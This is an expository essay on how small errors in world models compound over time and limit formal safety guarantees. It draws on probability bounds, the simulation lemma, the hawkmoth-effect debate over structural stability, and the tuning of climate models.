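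The model gets the first step right with probability at least 1 − *e*. If it does, it gets the second right with probability at least 1 − *e*, so it gets both right with probability at least (1 − *e*)². By the same reasoning, it gets all *n* steps right with probability at least (1 − *e*)ⁿ. When it does, what happens is something the model allows, so the proof covers it.

An *e* of 0.001 leaves a guarantee of 90% over 100 steps, about 37% over 1,000 steps and less than 0.01% over 10,000 steps, which take less than three hours at one step per second. To keep a 99% guarantee over 10,000 steps, *e* must be no more than about one in a million.

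The errors don't have to be independent, but *e* must be an upper limit on the chance of an error at each step given that none has happened yet. If an engineer knows only that the overall chance of error at each step is at most *e*, they can guarantee only that the chance of completing *n* steps without an error is at least 1 − *ne*, which is zero at 1,000 steps when *e* is 0.001.

The bound treats every model error as a violation, but some errors are harmless, such as leaving friction out of the spring equation. The real system's probability of avoiding a violation may therefore be much higher than (1 − *e*)ⁿ, but an engineer can claim this only by showing which errors are harmless.

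### Models that give probabilities

When a model gives probabilities, its error at each step is a matter of degree. For example, it might give a valve a 2% chance of sticking when the true chance is 3%. *Total variation distance* measures this error as the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. In this example, the distance is 0.01.

Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, studied random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. Their result implies that if the model's total variation distance from reality is at most *e* at each step, the probability of any event over *k* steps differs by at most 1 − (1 − *e*)ᵏ, which is never more than *ke*. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, prove a similar result using the overlap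 between the two distributions. If the distributions are drawn as overlaid bar charts, the area they share is 1 minus the total variation distance. Each step preserves at least a fraction 1 − *e* of the shared area, so at least (1 − *e*)ᵏ remains after *k* steps.

Suppose a verifier proves that the probability of failure within 100 steps is at most 1% in the model, and *e* is 0.001. The bound allows a difference of 9.5 percentage points, so the real probability could be as high as 10.5%. Such a difference is hard to notice in a single run. Bian and Abate show that if an observer sees one run, equally likely to come from the model or the real system, the chance of correctly guessing which is at most one half plus half the bound, or about 55% here. A few hundred runs would show the difference clearly, but a climate-like task may allow only one run.

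The bound can't be tightened, because in some cases the error equals it. Suppose a working pump never breaks in the model, but in reality it breaks with probability *e* at each step and stays broken. After *k* steps, the model's probability of a broken pump is too low by exactly 1 − (1 − *e*)ᵏ. *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (2024) confirms that the bound is tight and notes that it approaches 1 too quickly to be useful over long periods.

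### Harm that accumulates

Some specifications limit the total harm over time instead of the chance of a single event. The corresponding result for these is the *simulation lemma*, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002. It comes from reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error from numerical rewards. Each step gives a reward between 0 and 1, which could also measure harm. A reward *t* steps in the future is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is a number below 1, and the *value* of a way of acting is the expected total of these discounted rewards.

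If the model's rewards are wrong by at most *r* and its probabilities by a total variation distance of at most *e* per step, then by the original lemma the value calculated in the model is wrong by at most

*r*/(1 − γ) + γ*e*/(1 − γ)².

Lobel and Parr write the second term with an extra factor of ½, because their measure of distance is twice the total variation. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* derives a version twice as loose.

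With a discount factor of γ, the effective number of steps is 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99. Errors in the model's transition probabilities matter more than errors in its rewards, because their effect grows with the square of the number of steps. If the model has a probability *e* of diverging from the world at each step, the probability that it has diverged by step *t* is about *te*, and summing this over *n* steps gives roughly *en*²/2.

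This sum counts some of the probability more than once. With γ at 0.99 and *e* at 0.02, the original lemma allows an error of 198 in a value that can't exceed 100. Lobel and Parr replace the lemma's bound with 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − *r*)/(1 − γ(1 − *e*)), which gives 66 if the rewards are exact. When *e* is 0.001, the old bound is 9.9 and the new one is 9.0. Lobel and Parr also prove that no smaller bound holds in every case. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that further improvement has to come from how developers train the model.

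### Errors that grow and errors that shrink

Total variation is a poor measure for a model that is always slightly off. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018) point out in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* that two predictions that don't overlap have a total variation distance of 1, however close together they are. A model that always places a robot a millimetre from its true position therefore has an *e* of 1, so (1 − *e*)ⁿ is zero. For such models, we need to know the size of the error.

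Let *d* be the largest error the model makes in one step when it starts from the true state. Let *L* be the stretching factor, so that two states a distance *x* apart are at most *Lx* apart one step later. After one step, the gap between model and reality is at most *d*. The next step stretches that gap to at most *Ld* and adds a new error of up to *d*. After *n* steps the gap is at most

*d*(1 + *L* + *L*² + … + *L*ⁿ⁻¹) = *d*(*L*ⁿ − 1)/(*L* − 1).

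If *L* is exactly 1, the sum is simply *nd*. The table shows the result when *d* is 0.005:

| Steps | *L* = 0.5 | *L* = 1 | *L* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 4 | 0.0094 | 0.02 | 0.075 |
| 8 | 0.00996 | 0.04 | 1.275 |
| 16 | 0.0099998 | 0.08 | 328 |

When *L* is 0.5, the gap never exceeds 2*d*, or 0.01, however long the system runs. When *L* is 2, the gap can exceed 1 after 8 steps. A better model doesn't help much in that case, because making *d* a thousand times smaller only delays this to 18 steps.

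Asadi and colleagues prove a version of this bound for random systems and show that it is tight for deterministic linear ones. In their theorem, *L* can be the smaller of the model's and the real system's stretching factors. This helps a verifier because it can calculate the model's factor from the model's equations. Finding *d*, however, requires comparing the model with the real system.

In chaotic systems, such as the atmosphere or a one-line equation called the logistic map, small differences between two starting states grow, on average, until they are about as large as the system allows. Errors in learned world models grow at varying rates. *SmallWorlds* (2025) tested several models over increasing numbers of steps in simple simulated environments. The error of one model, MoSim, started fairly low but grew exponentially, while the errors of three others grew much less. On a task with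 a spinning object, the error even fell, probably because the object came to rest and became easy to predict. Accuracy over a few steps is therefore weak evidence of accuracy over many. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, adds that a short simulated run can be useful without showing that a long-term safety condition holds, because the harm may occur after the model has stopped being reliable.

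### Why feedback helps

Suppose the tank's valve followed a timer instead of the gauge. In the model, the water rises for 11 time units and falls for 5.5 in each cycle, which brings the level back to 1. If the water really rises at a rate of 1.05 instead of 1, each cycle ends 0.55 higher than the last. The first peak is at 12.55 and the second at 13.1, which is over the rim. With the gauge, the controller sends "close" at 10 in every cycle, so the peak is always 12.1. A difference in level at the start of a cycle carries over in full to the next cycle with the timer but disappears with the gauge, so *L* per cycle is 1 with the timer and 0 with the gauge.

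Feedback can also control a system that stretches gaps. Suppose the gap between the real state and the planned one doubles at every step without intervention. A controller that measures the gap and corrects by 1.5 times its size leaves 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 of it, so error adds up as in the first column of the table instead of the last. But the guarantee now depends on the sensor. If the measurement is off by up to 0.002, the correction is off by up to 0.003, and *d* rises from 0.005 to 0.008.

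Control engineers use this to surround the planned path with a "tube" that the real state can't leave. *A Simple and Efficient Tube-based Robust Output Feedback Model Predictive Control Scheme* (2019) calculates the tube's width and tightens the safety limits by that much, so a plan that meets the tightened limits in the model keeps the real system within the original ones. *Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control* (2021), a tutorial, gives similar guarantees for controllers with learned parts if the learning error has a known bound.

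Weather forecasters correct errors in another way, by starting each forecast from new readings. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) lists a similar technique for learned models among several that reduce compounding error without eliminating it. New readings improve the next forecast but don't change the weather. A verifier that has to certify a system a year in advance can't use next month's readings, but it can model a controller that will use them. This works only if the controller can observe the problem and is strong enough to correct it in time.

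### Where could the error bound come from?

Every bound so far takes *e* or *d* as given. Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, survey ways to get formal guarantees from limited data. They write that the mismatch between a fitted model and the true system "remains difficult to quantify", and describe several ways to extend conclusions from observed to unobserved behaviour.

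If an engineer checks *N* randomly chosen steps and the model gets them all right, the engineer can be 95% confident that its error rate per step, *e*, is below about 3/*N*. Showing that *e* is below one in a million therefore takes about three million checks without an error. This bound applies only to further steps drawn in the same way. Dalrymple and colleagues say one should assume that conditions will shift, because the use of powerful AI is likely to create new situations.

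Another option is to assume that the error changes gradually from one state to the next. Suppose the error is at most 0.001 at every measured point, and moving a distance *x* changes it by at most 0.2*x*. Then it is at most 0.005 anywhere within 0.02 of a measured point. For one variable that ranges from 0 to 1, this takes 25 measurements. Covering ten such variables the same way takes 25¹⁰ measurements, or about 95 trillion. The measurements also can't establish the figure of 0.2, since the error might jump between two measured points.

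Engineers need fewer measurements if they know something about the system's structure. For example, if opening a valve further never reduces the flow, the flow through a half-open valve must lie between the flows through a closed one and a fully open one.

### Average error and unvisited states

Developers usually report a model's accuracy as an average over past data. A guarantee needs a limit on the error in every state the system may reach, and an average doesn't provide one. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) gives the example of a delivery robot that has trained in a warehouse's main corridor and then discovers a shortcut. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but forklifts use it.

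Suppose 1 in 10,000 of the recorded steps were in the shortcut, and the model is wrong about all of those and right about everything else. Its average error rate on the recorded steps is 0.0001. If the robot now spends half its time in the shortcut, the model is wrong half the time. If the records had contained no steps in the shortcut, the measured error would have been zero, but the robot would have been in the same danger.

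Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, proved a bound that accounts for this mismatch. For each state-action pair, they divide the share of time the new controller spends there by the pair's share of the data. The average error under the new controller can be at most *c* times the average error on the data, where *c* is the largest of these ratios. In the warehouse, *c* is 0.5/0.0001, or 5,000, so an average error of 0.0001 on the data could be as high as 0.5 under the new controller. In general, *c* has no upper limit, and a controller that plans with the model may even favour states where an error makes a dangerous route look good.

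Ross and Bagnell illustrate the problem with a helicopter. Developers fit a model to flights near an expert's path, and the resulting controller then strays into regions where the model is inaccurate. The remedy is to run the controller, add the new flight data to the existing data, refit the model and repeat. They tried this on a simulated helicopter. With a real one, each round would mean flying a controller that nobody had yet shown to be safe.

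The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* gives a way to limit the largest model error over all states, which is to try every action many times in every state. This requires a system that can be put into any state at will. The method is impractical for a national power grid, because nobody will repeatedly push one to the edge of collapse to check the model's accuracy there.

A low average prediction error can mislead even in familiar situations. Some world models predict their own compressed description of a scene instead of the scene itself. In a control experiment for *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, Min, Li and colleagues (2026) removed the part of the training that keeps the descriptions of different scenes distinct. The descriptions became much more alike, which made them very easy to predict. The prediction error fell by a factor of about 10,000, but the success rate also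 fell on every task.

Engineers don't need an error bound everywhere if they can choose a region of states, bound *d* inside it and prove that the system never leaves. *Bilinear Koopman-Based Robust Model Predictive Control for Unknown Nonlinear Systems* (2026) contains a result that such a proof can use. At each step inside the region, feedback shrinks the existing gap between model and reality by a fixed factor, and the model adds a new error of bounded size. While the real state is inside the region, the bound on *d* applies to the next step, so the real state stays close to the model's. If the model's state also stays far enough from the edge, the real state is still inside after that step, and the argument repeats.

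However, the region is defined by the model's variables. For the tank, these are the water level and the valve position, and both can have the same values on a dry day as in a storm. An engineer who measured *d* in dry weather would have no limit on the error once the gutter began to run, even though the tank was still in the region.

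## Can a nearly correct model give badly wrong probabilities?

When small errors grow at every step, forecasters usually give probabilities instead of predicting a single outcome. A forecaster who can't tell whether it will rain on Saturday may still know that the chance is 30%. A safety specification that limits the probability of harm relies on the same idea. *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (Frigg, Bradley and colleagues, 2014) argues that if a nonlinear model, whose output doesn't change in proportion to its input, has even the slightest structural error, people can't rely on its probabilities to place bets, set insurance premiums or make policy.

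They call this the *hawkmoth effect*. Erica Thompson, who later co-wrote *Escape from model-land*, coined the name in 2013 by analogy with the butterfly effect, the growth of small differences between starting states in a chaotic system. If the equations are right, an ensemble of runs from different starting states largely solves that problem. Its probabilities get vaguer over time, but they remain as informative as the readings allow.

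The hawkmoth effect arises from errors in a model's equations. Every run in such an ensemble uses the same slightly wrong equations, and Frigg and colleagues know of no comparable remedy for these errors.

### Fish in a pond

Their demonstration is a story about two apprentices who forecast the number of fish in a pond. The density *x* is the number of fish per cubic metre as a share of the most the pond can hold, so it lies between 0 and 1. The senior apprentice knows the true rule for how *x* changes each week but can't measure *x* exactly. The freshman can't measure it exactly either, and he uses a slightly wrong rule, the *logistic map*, which gives next week's density as

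4*x*(1 − *x*).

The true rule, the *quartic map*, gives

0.9 × 4*x*(1 − *x*) + 0.32 × *x*(1 − 2*x*² + *x*³).

The formulas give nearly the same results. When the freshman's rule gives *u*, the true rule gives *u* − 0.02*u*(1 − *u*), so his error over one week is at most 0.005, reached when *u* is 0.5. He assumes that a rule this accurate will also give nearly correct probabilities, however far ahead he forecasts.

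To test this, Frigg and colleagues took 1,024 starting densities close to the true one, ran each through both rules, and counted how many landed in each of 32 equal bins. The two forecasts overlapped fairly well after two and four weeks, but barely after eight. The freshman gave high probabilities to densities that didn't occur and very low ones to the density that did.

A calculation with one starting density shows how this happens:

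| Starting density | Freshman's forecast for week 8 | True density in week 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.3 | 0.448 | 0.345 |
| Between 0.2999 and 0.3001 | 0.420 to 0.475 | 0.319 to 0.372 |

More precise readings of the starting density make the freshman's forecast narrower without making it more accurate. In the second row, the two ranges don't overlap. Both rules roughly double small gaps each week on average, so the uncertainty about the start and the error from the wrong rule grow at about the same rate, but the error is larger to begin with. If he knew only that the density started between 0.299 and 0.301, his forecast would run from 0.19 to 0.72, which is vague but includes the truth.

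Frigg and colleagues repeated the experiment with 2,048 randomly chosen starting distributions, in case the original one was unlucky. They measured disagreement by *relative entropy*, which adds up *p* ln(*p*/*q*) over the bins, where *p* is the freshman's probability for a bin and *q* is the true one. It is 0 when the forecasts are identical, and in this experiment it could not exceed about 10.4. After eight weeks, only about a quarter of the pairs of forecasts agreed well. Almost half scored 7 or more, about as bad as the original pair's 8.23. The freshman cannot use only the good forecasts, because he cannot tell which ones they are without the true rule.

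### The casino

The freshman's four-week forecasts still looked good, so Frigg and colleagues tested whether they were good enough to bet on. In their story, he opens a casino where gamblers bet on which bin will contain the density four weeks later. A winning bet on a bin he gives probability *p* pays 1/*p* times the stake, so the bets would break even on average if his probabilities were right.

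Nine gamblers, who knew no more about the pond than the casino's owner did, started with £1,000 each and bet a tenth of their money every round. One bet only on bins to which the owner gave more than a 1 in 2 chance, another on bins between 1 in 4 and 1 in 2, and so on down to bins at or below 1 in 256. After 2,500 rounds, seven had at least ten times their starting money and two were broke. Frigg and colleagues then ran the casino from 2,048 starting distributions, giving it £1,000,000 each time. It went bankrupt after a few rounds in most runs, and within 40 rounds in all of them.

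The gamblers don't need any special knowledge, because wrong probabilities always make some bets profitable. If the freshman gives a bin probability *p* and its true probability is *q*, a £1 bet on it returns £*q*/*p* on average. Probabilities add up to 1, so if some of his are too high, others must be too low, and bets on those bins make money on average. The casino loses most from errors in very small probabilities. A £100 bet on a bin that held only one of the freshman's 1,024 points pays £102,400 if it wins. A certified probability of catastrophe would also be very small.

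The test is harsher than most uses of a forecast, because the casino charges no margin and accepts bets on every bin. As a remedy, Frigg and colleagues tried setting a minimum probability and never offering odds longer than it allows. With a minimum of 0.05, two gamblers still made money, and with 0.1 only one did. With 0.2 the casino survived, but a verifier that used the same minimum could never certify a probability of harm below 20%. The freshman also can't work out the right minimum from his model, so he would have to try several against the real pond.

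### The argument from structural stability

The pond example shows only that the effect can happen. Frigg and colleagues argued that it is common, using the mathematics of how a system's behavior changes when its equations change. Roughly, a system is *structurally stable* if a small enough change to its equations changes its trajectories only slightly.

Mathematicians first studied this for systems with two variables that change continuously over time. Any such system has structurally stable ones arbitrarily close to it, so stability is the normal case. But these two-variable systems can't be chaotic. In 1966 Stephen Smale showed that some systems with more variables have no stable system close to them. Mathematicians later worked out exactly which systems are stable. The main condition is that, in each direction, the system either consistently stretches small gaps or consistently shrinks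 them.

Frigg and colleagues saw no sign that complicated systems such as the climate meet this condition. If the true system isn't stable, they argued, a slightly wrong model will eventually follow a different trajectory from the true system, even from the same starting state, and one would expect its probabilities to drift from the true ones too. They admitted that these last steps were "plausibility assumptions" and that they knew of no rigorous proofs. Even so, they concluded that people who use nonlinear models for prediction should have to show that their models are structurally stable.

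### The reply from Winsberg's group

The philosopher Eric Winsberg and several co-authors have disputed this in a series of papers. In the most mathematical of these, *An Antidote for Hawkmoths* (2018), Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg argue that a lack of structural stability is a much weaker property than chaos. In the strong form of chaos that ruins forecasts, almost all nearby starting states move apart exponentially fast. A system lacks structural stability if, however small the allowed changes to its equations, at least one of them alters the overall pattern of trajectories. The other changes may all leave that pattern intact, and even the exception may move the trajectories only a tiny distance. They point out that the solar system is structurally unstable, yet astronomers predict it extremely well.

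We also can't say that *most* nearby models go wrong, because possible equations have no natural measure of size. Starting states do have one, such as length or volume, which gives a meaning to "almost all nearby states". Smale's theorem doesn't supply a measure for equations, because it concerns which systems lie close to which others, and that doesn't determine how likely a system is to be of a given kind. For example, every point on a line has rational numbers arbitrarily close to it, but a point chosen at random has probability zero of being rational.

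The pond doesn't illustrate structural stability either, according to Nabergall and colleagues. The standard definition applies only to rules that one can run backwards. The logistic map turns both 0.3 and 0.7 into 0.84, so someone who knows only that the density is now 0.84 can't tell whether it was 0.3 or 0.7 a week ago.

These points are convincing, and they leave the general argument with little support. Another of their objections is weaker. They say that a small one-step error is too easy a test of closeness, because you can add any bounded function to a model and still pass the test, if you first multiply the function by a small enough number. It is then no surprise that some models that pass the test behave very differently. This is true, but the two pond rules are closer than the test requires. Their slopes differ by at most 0.08, while the slope of the logistic map reaches 4. Nabergall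 and colleagues also plot the difference between the rules for densities from −2 to 3 and find that it becomes large, but a pond can't have a density below 0 or above 1.

Nabergall and colleagues also rely on practical experience. Climate scientists and meteorologists report that small changes to their models usually have small effects. Nabergall and colleagues list several exceptions. Seven to ten days before Hurricane Sandy reached the American coast in 2012, the main European weather model predicted very accurately that it would hit New York, while the American model predicted it would go out to sea. The differences between the models mattered more than uncertainty about the starting state. The ozone hole over the pole depends on chemical reactions on the surface of certain clouds, and a model without those reactions wouldn't produce it from any starting state. Nabergall and colleagues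 also accept that errors in weather forecasts grow mainly because of structural error. But they reject a general presumption against nonlinear models, and want people to look at the evidence for each model and each use.

Such a presumption could also rule out too much. Frigg and colleagues were mainly worried about detailed projections, such as those that gave probabilities for small areas of the United Kingdom decades ahead. They wrote that their argument cast no doubt on human-caused climate change. In a 2017 draft of their paper, Nabergall and colleagues replied that the argument, if sound, would apply beyond detailed projections. Nobody can observe an Earth without human emissions, so scientists need models to estimate how much of the warming people have caused, and those models are nonlinear too.

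Frigg and Smith (2022), in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, answered that the criticisms fail. They restated their claim as follows: *if* a model's dynamics are structurally unstable, structural error limits in principle how well the model can provide probabilities for decisions. This is narrower than the 2014 claim, which covered any nonlinear model with a slight structural error. But it still relies on the step from structural instability to bad probabilities, which Nabergall and colleagues dispute and the 2014 paper called a plausibility assumption.

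### Models that fit all the data

In *Structural Chaos*, Mayo-Wilson (2015) proved a version of the hawkmoth effect without using structural stability. He starts from a continuous rule that is chaotic in the sense that states from any region can end up in any other region. He shows that for any starting state, target region and maximum one-step error, however small, the following holds at every sufficiently late time: some rule within that error of the original takes the starting state into the target region at that time.

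The proof changes the rule at a single state. Suppose the system passes through state *s*. Because the system is chaotic, some state very close to *s* leads to the target. The altered rule sends *s* to wherever the original rule sends that neighbour, and is otherwise the same. If nobody has measured what happens at *s*, the altered rule fits all the existing data exactly as well as the original.

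Few scientists would take such a rule seriously, because it jumps at one state. For a system like the pond, a smooth but very narrow bump around *s* would have the same effect, but it is hardly more plausible. The theorem also shows only that such neighbours exist, not that they are common. Mayo-Wilson compares his result to the problem of induction, which is that past observations are always compatible with many different futures. To exclude these neighbours, a modeller needs a reason besides the data, such as a physical law that rules out narrow bumps.

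### Does chaos matter at all?

In *Climate Models and the Irrelevance of Chaos*, Corey Dethier (2021) argues that both groups have paid too much attention to the analogy with chaos, because chaos-like behaviour is neither necessary nor sufficient for a bad prediction. The solar system is chaotic, but small differences take about five million years to grow by a factor of 2.7, so we can still predict next year's eclipses. Conversely, if the initial uncertainty is already too large for the decision at hand, a prediction can be useless even if the uncertainty doesn't grow. Whether a prediction is good enough depends on how much error the user can tolerate and over what period.

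He suggests asking instead whether a conclusion is *safe*, meaning that the evidence would support it about as well if the assumptions behind it were slightly different. The alternative assumptions to consider are those that the evidence leaves reasonably likely, whether or not their equations look similar to the original ones. If a thermometer reads −5°C, the conclusion that it is freezing outside is fairly safe, because it would still hold if the reading were off by a modest amount. The same conclusion is less safe if the thermometer reads −1°C.

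A tiny change in an assumption can reverse a conclusion even when no error grows over time, as an example from astronomy shows. If a planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus, one can derive that gravity weakens with the square of the distance. If the sun is at the centre of the ellipse instead, the same reasoning gives a force that increases in proportion to the distance. Most planets' orbits are so nearly circular that seventeenth-century astronomers could hardly have told the two cases apart. The derivation was therefore poor evidence for the law of gravity, although the law turned out to be accurate.

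Dethier thinks the argument from Frigg's group gives no new reason to distrust climate models, because scientists already learn much more about the models' faults by testing them. He doesn't claim the argument is right, but says that if it is, it explains why the models aren't more precise and why projections for a single town are unlikely to become reliable soon.

### What this means for a certified probability of harm

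Suppose that harm occurs if the density of fish is below 0.4 in week eight, and that the density starts between 0.2999 and 0.3001. A verifier that uses the freshman's rule can prove that the probability of harm is zero, because every density the rule forecasts for week eight is at least 0.42. But harm is certain in the pond, even though the proof contains no mistake and the model is accurate to within 0.005 over any single week.

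A verifier could avoid the false certificate by including the model's error in the calculation. The logistic map can multiply small gaps by up to 4 each week. With one-step errors of up to 0.005, the bound on accumulated error exceeds the pond's whole range by week five, so the verifier would not certify anything about a particular density in week eight. The false certificate arises when someone calculates a probability inside a single model and reports it as the probability in the world.

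If Frigg and colleagues are right, anyone who wants to certify an AI system with a nonlinear world model has to show that small changes to the model's equations would not change its probabilities much. Accurate one-step predictions would not be enough. They think this is hard to show for the climate. It may be easier for equipment that engineers design, because they can add feedback that shrinks gaps, as the tank's gauge does.

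If Nabergall and colleagues are right, there is no general reason to accept or reject such a certificate. Its value depends on how well the model has performed in that particular use. Developers can check this for a weather-like task. For a climate-like task, they may have only the general experience that small changes usually have small effects, which is weak support for a claim that the chance of catastrophe is below one in a million. A single badly behaved neighbour matters little to a forecaster who wants to be right most of the time, but a verifier has to cover every model the evidence allows. Nabergall and colleagues suggest working out which kinds of equations could describe a given system, which might exclude many of the troublesome neighbours. A verifier can also use Dethier's test, repeating its calculation under other plausible assumptions to see whether the certified limit changes.

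### Particular weeks and long-run averages

When Frigg and colleagues continued the pond experiment to weeks 16 and 32, the two forecast distributions became similar again. By then neither forecast depended much on the starting density, and both resembled the logistic map's long-run distribution, which gives the share of weeks in which the density falls in each bin. In the freshman's model, for example, the density is above 0.9 in about a fifth of all weeks. The agreement between the forecasts suggests that the true share is similar, even though he can't use his model to predict whether week eight will be one of those weeks.

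Climate scientists rely on the same distinction. They explained on their blog, RealClimate (2005), that model errors make every weather forecast diverge from the real weather within days, however good the starting data, but don't necessarily prevent climate predictions. Winsberg and a co-author made a similar point against Frigg's group.

Frigg and colleagues answer that the pond may be an exception. Two similar rules need not have similar long-run distributions, and nobody has rigorously proved that the two pond rules do. The climate may not have a fixed long-run distribution at all, because the conditions that drive it keep changing. So a certificate that a power grid will fail in at most one hour in 10,000 needs separate evidence that the model gets the long-run share of failure hours right, and that this share will stay the same while the certificate is in force.

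Coarse limits are easier to defend than precise predictions, which are more sensitive to small errors in the equations. Both rules keep the density between 0 and 1 every week, and Frigg and colleagues accept that one can predict such limits reliably even though the exact density remains unpredictable. If fish are harmed only when the density exceeds 1, the freshman can certify the pond as safe indefinitely with his slightly wrong rule. But if they are harmed when it exceeds 0.9 in one particular week, he can't certify anything useful beyond the first few weeks.

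## What have climate models shown about processes they cannot represent directly?

Unlike Frigg and colleagues, who invented the error in the freshman's rule, climate modellers have to find the errors in their models. They know that many of these errors come from clouds. According to *The Art and Science of Climate Model Tuning* (Hourdin, Mauritsen and colleagues, 2017), the grid cells of a global model are typically 25 to 300 km wide. A fair-weather cumulus cloud is often less than a kilometre across, so a cell 100 km wide can contain thousands of these clouds, but the model stores only one temperature and one humidity for the whole cell at each height.

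Climate models have to account for clouds, because clouds reflect sunlight and trap heat. Modellers rely on parameterizations, which use the values the model stores to estimate the combined effect of everything too small for the grid.

### A formula in place of a cloud

Cloud forms where the relative humidity reaches 100%. If a cell's average humidity is 80%, applying this rule to the whole cell gives a clear sky, although some patches of the real air would be moist enough for cloud. Sundqvist, Berge and Kristjánsson (1989) used a formula that allows for such patches. If *H* is the average humidity and *H*₀ is the humidity at which the first clouds appear, the share of the cell covered by cloud is

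*C* = 1 − √((1 − *H*)/(1 − *H*₀)).

The formula follows from two assumptions. The air in the cloudy part is at 100% humidity, and the humidity of the clear part rises linearly with cloud cover, from *H*₀ when there is no cloud to 100% when cloud covers the cell. Averaging the two parts gives 1 − *H* = (1 − *C*)²(1 − *H*₀), which rearranges to the formula.

At 80% humidity, the formula gives 18% cloud cover if *H*₀ is 0.7 and 29% if it is 0.6. Modellers have to choose *H*₀ because it describes a whole grid cell and no instrument measures it. The straight line is also an assumption. If the humidity of real clear air follows a curve, or follows different lines over land and sea, the formula has a structural error that no value of *H*₀ can remove.

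Some more elaborate formulas represent all the cumulus clouds in a cell as a single plume of warm, moist air rising from the surface. The modeller then has to set values such as the rate at which the plume mixes with the surrounding air.

### Tuning

Modellers adjust such parameters until the model matches chosen observations, a process they call *tuning*. Of the 23 modelling centres that Hourdin and colleagues surveyed in 2014, 22 did this. Most of them considered the decisive target to be the balance between the energy the Earth absorbs from the sun and the energy it sends back to space. They adjusted cloud parameters most often.

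They have little choice, because a change of 1 watt per square metre in the energy balance typically changes a model's average temperature by 0.5 to 1.5°C. Clouds cool the Earth by about 20 watts per square metre, so a 5% error in their effect can shift the model's temperature by roughly 1°C, about as much as the Earth had warmed between the start of the industrial era and the time of the survey.

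Several settings may match the observations equally well. In *Tuning the climate of a global model* (2012), Mauritsen, Stevens and colleagues presented three versions of one model with different but plausible tunings. The choice of tuning affected the model's response to carbon dioxide less than they had expected, though a later version of the same model behaved differently.

A model can also match observations for the wrong reasons. The climate model GFDL-CM3 warmed too little over the twentieth century. After finalizing it, its developers found that they could get more realistic warming by making cloud droplets turn to rain at a smaller size, but that size was smaller than observations support. Hourdin and colleagues call this kind of fitting *overtuning*. It can also obstruct improvements, because if the errors in the old formula for a process were cancelling other errors, a better formula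 may make the whole model match observations less well.

Tuning can also reveal structural errors. If the best value of a parameter lies outside its plausible range, or differs from one region to another, the formula is probably wrong. Modellers use this idea in a method called history matching. They rule out unacceptable parameter values, allowing for errors in both the observations and the model, and keep all the others rather than searching for the best ones.

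### Two errors that cancel

The tank's inflow and valve delay could both be wrong and still give the right peak level. Climate models offer a more important case. Greenhouse gases warm the Earth, while *aerosols*, the fine particles in polluted air, mostly cool it by reflecting sunlight and brightening clouds. Scientists know the warming effect of the gases fairly well but are much less sure of the cooling effect of aerosols. For gradual changes, Hourdin and colleagues give an approximate formula for the warming:

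Δ*T* = *F*/(*κ* + *b*).

Here *F* is the net change in the energy balance from gases and aerosols. For each degree of warming, *κ* is the extra heat that goes into the deep ocean and *b* is the extra heat that escapes to space. If clouds thin as the Earth warms, they let in more sunlight, which makes *b* smaller.

Suppose greenhouse gases have so far added 2.6 watts per square metre and *κ* is 0.8. In Model A, *b* is 1.2 and the aerosol effect is −0.6. In Model B, *b* is 0.6, which is too low, and the aerosol effect is −1.2, which is too strong.

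| | Warming in model A | Warming in model B |
|---|---|---|
| Past record | 2.0/2.0 = 1.0°C | 1.4/1.4 = 1.0°C |
| Greenhouse effect doubles, aerosols unchanged | 4.6/2.0 = 2.3°C | 4.0/1.4 = 2.9°C |
| Greenhouse effect doubles, aerosols gone | 5.2/2.0 = 2.6°C | 5.2/1.4 = 3.7°C |

Two climate models can match past warming equally well if one responds more strongly to heating but also assumes more cooling from air pollution. As the air gets cleaner and carbon dioxide rises, the errors in these two effects no longer cancel. In 2007 Jeffrey Kiehl found that real models that responded more strongly to a given amount of heating tended to have less net heating over the twentieth century, so they agreed on past warming better than one would expect. The pattern was less clear in the next generation of models.

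*Tuning the MPI‐ESM1.2 Global Climate Model* (Mauritsen and Roeckner, 2020) describes how the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology in Germany handled the problem. The institute's old model had an *equilibrium climate sensitivity* (the eventual warming if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubles) of 3.5°C. Its developers then corrected several programming errors in the formulas for clouds, convection and turbulence, so the program carried out its equations more faithfully. But low tropical clouds in the corrected model dissipated quickly as it warmed, which raised the sensitivity to about 7°C, a much less believable result.

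The modelers reduced the model's climate sensitivity to 2.8°C, mainly by increasing the rate at which shallow clouds mix with the surrounding air. But in the 2012 tests, the usual tuning parameters had hardly affected sensitivity. A developer who varies a world model's parameters and finds that a guarantee barely changes should therefore repeat the test after every revision of the equations.

Mauritsen and Roeckner also calculated the effect of keeping the sensitivity at 7°C and making the aerosol cooling more than twice as strong. The total warming would have looked right, but the simulated climate would have been too cold from the 1960s to the early 2000s. Aerosol cooling grew until the 1970s and then levelled off, while the greenhouse effect kept rising, so the two errors could not cancel in every decade. Checking a model against each decade of the record can therefore reveal errors that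 checking only the total warming would miss.

Their final model tracks the observed warming very well, but because they tuned it to do so, the match is no longer an out-of-sample test. In the 2014 survey, 35% of centres rated twentieth-century warming as very important or decisive in developing their models, while 30% said they would not consider it at all.

### The models that ran hot

Modelling centres around the world run the same experiments and compare the results in the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP). Climate sensitivities in the fifth phase, CMIP5, ranged from 2.1 to 4.7°C. *Causes of Higher Climate Sensitivity in CMIP6 Models* (Zelinka, Myers and colleagues, 2020) found that the range in the sixth phase was 1.8 to 5.6°C and that the average had risen from 3.3 to 3.9°C. Only the increase in spread was statistically significant.

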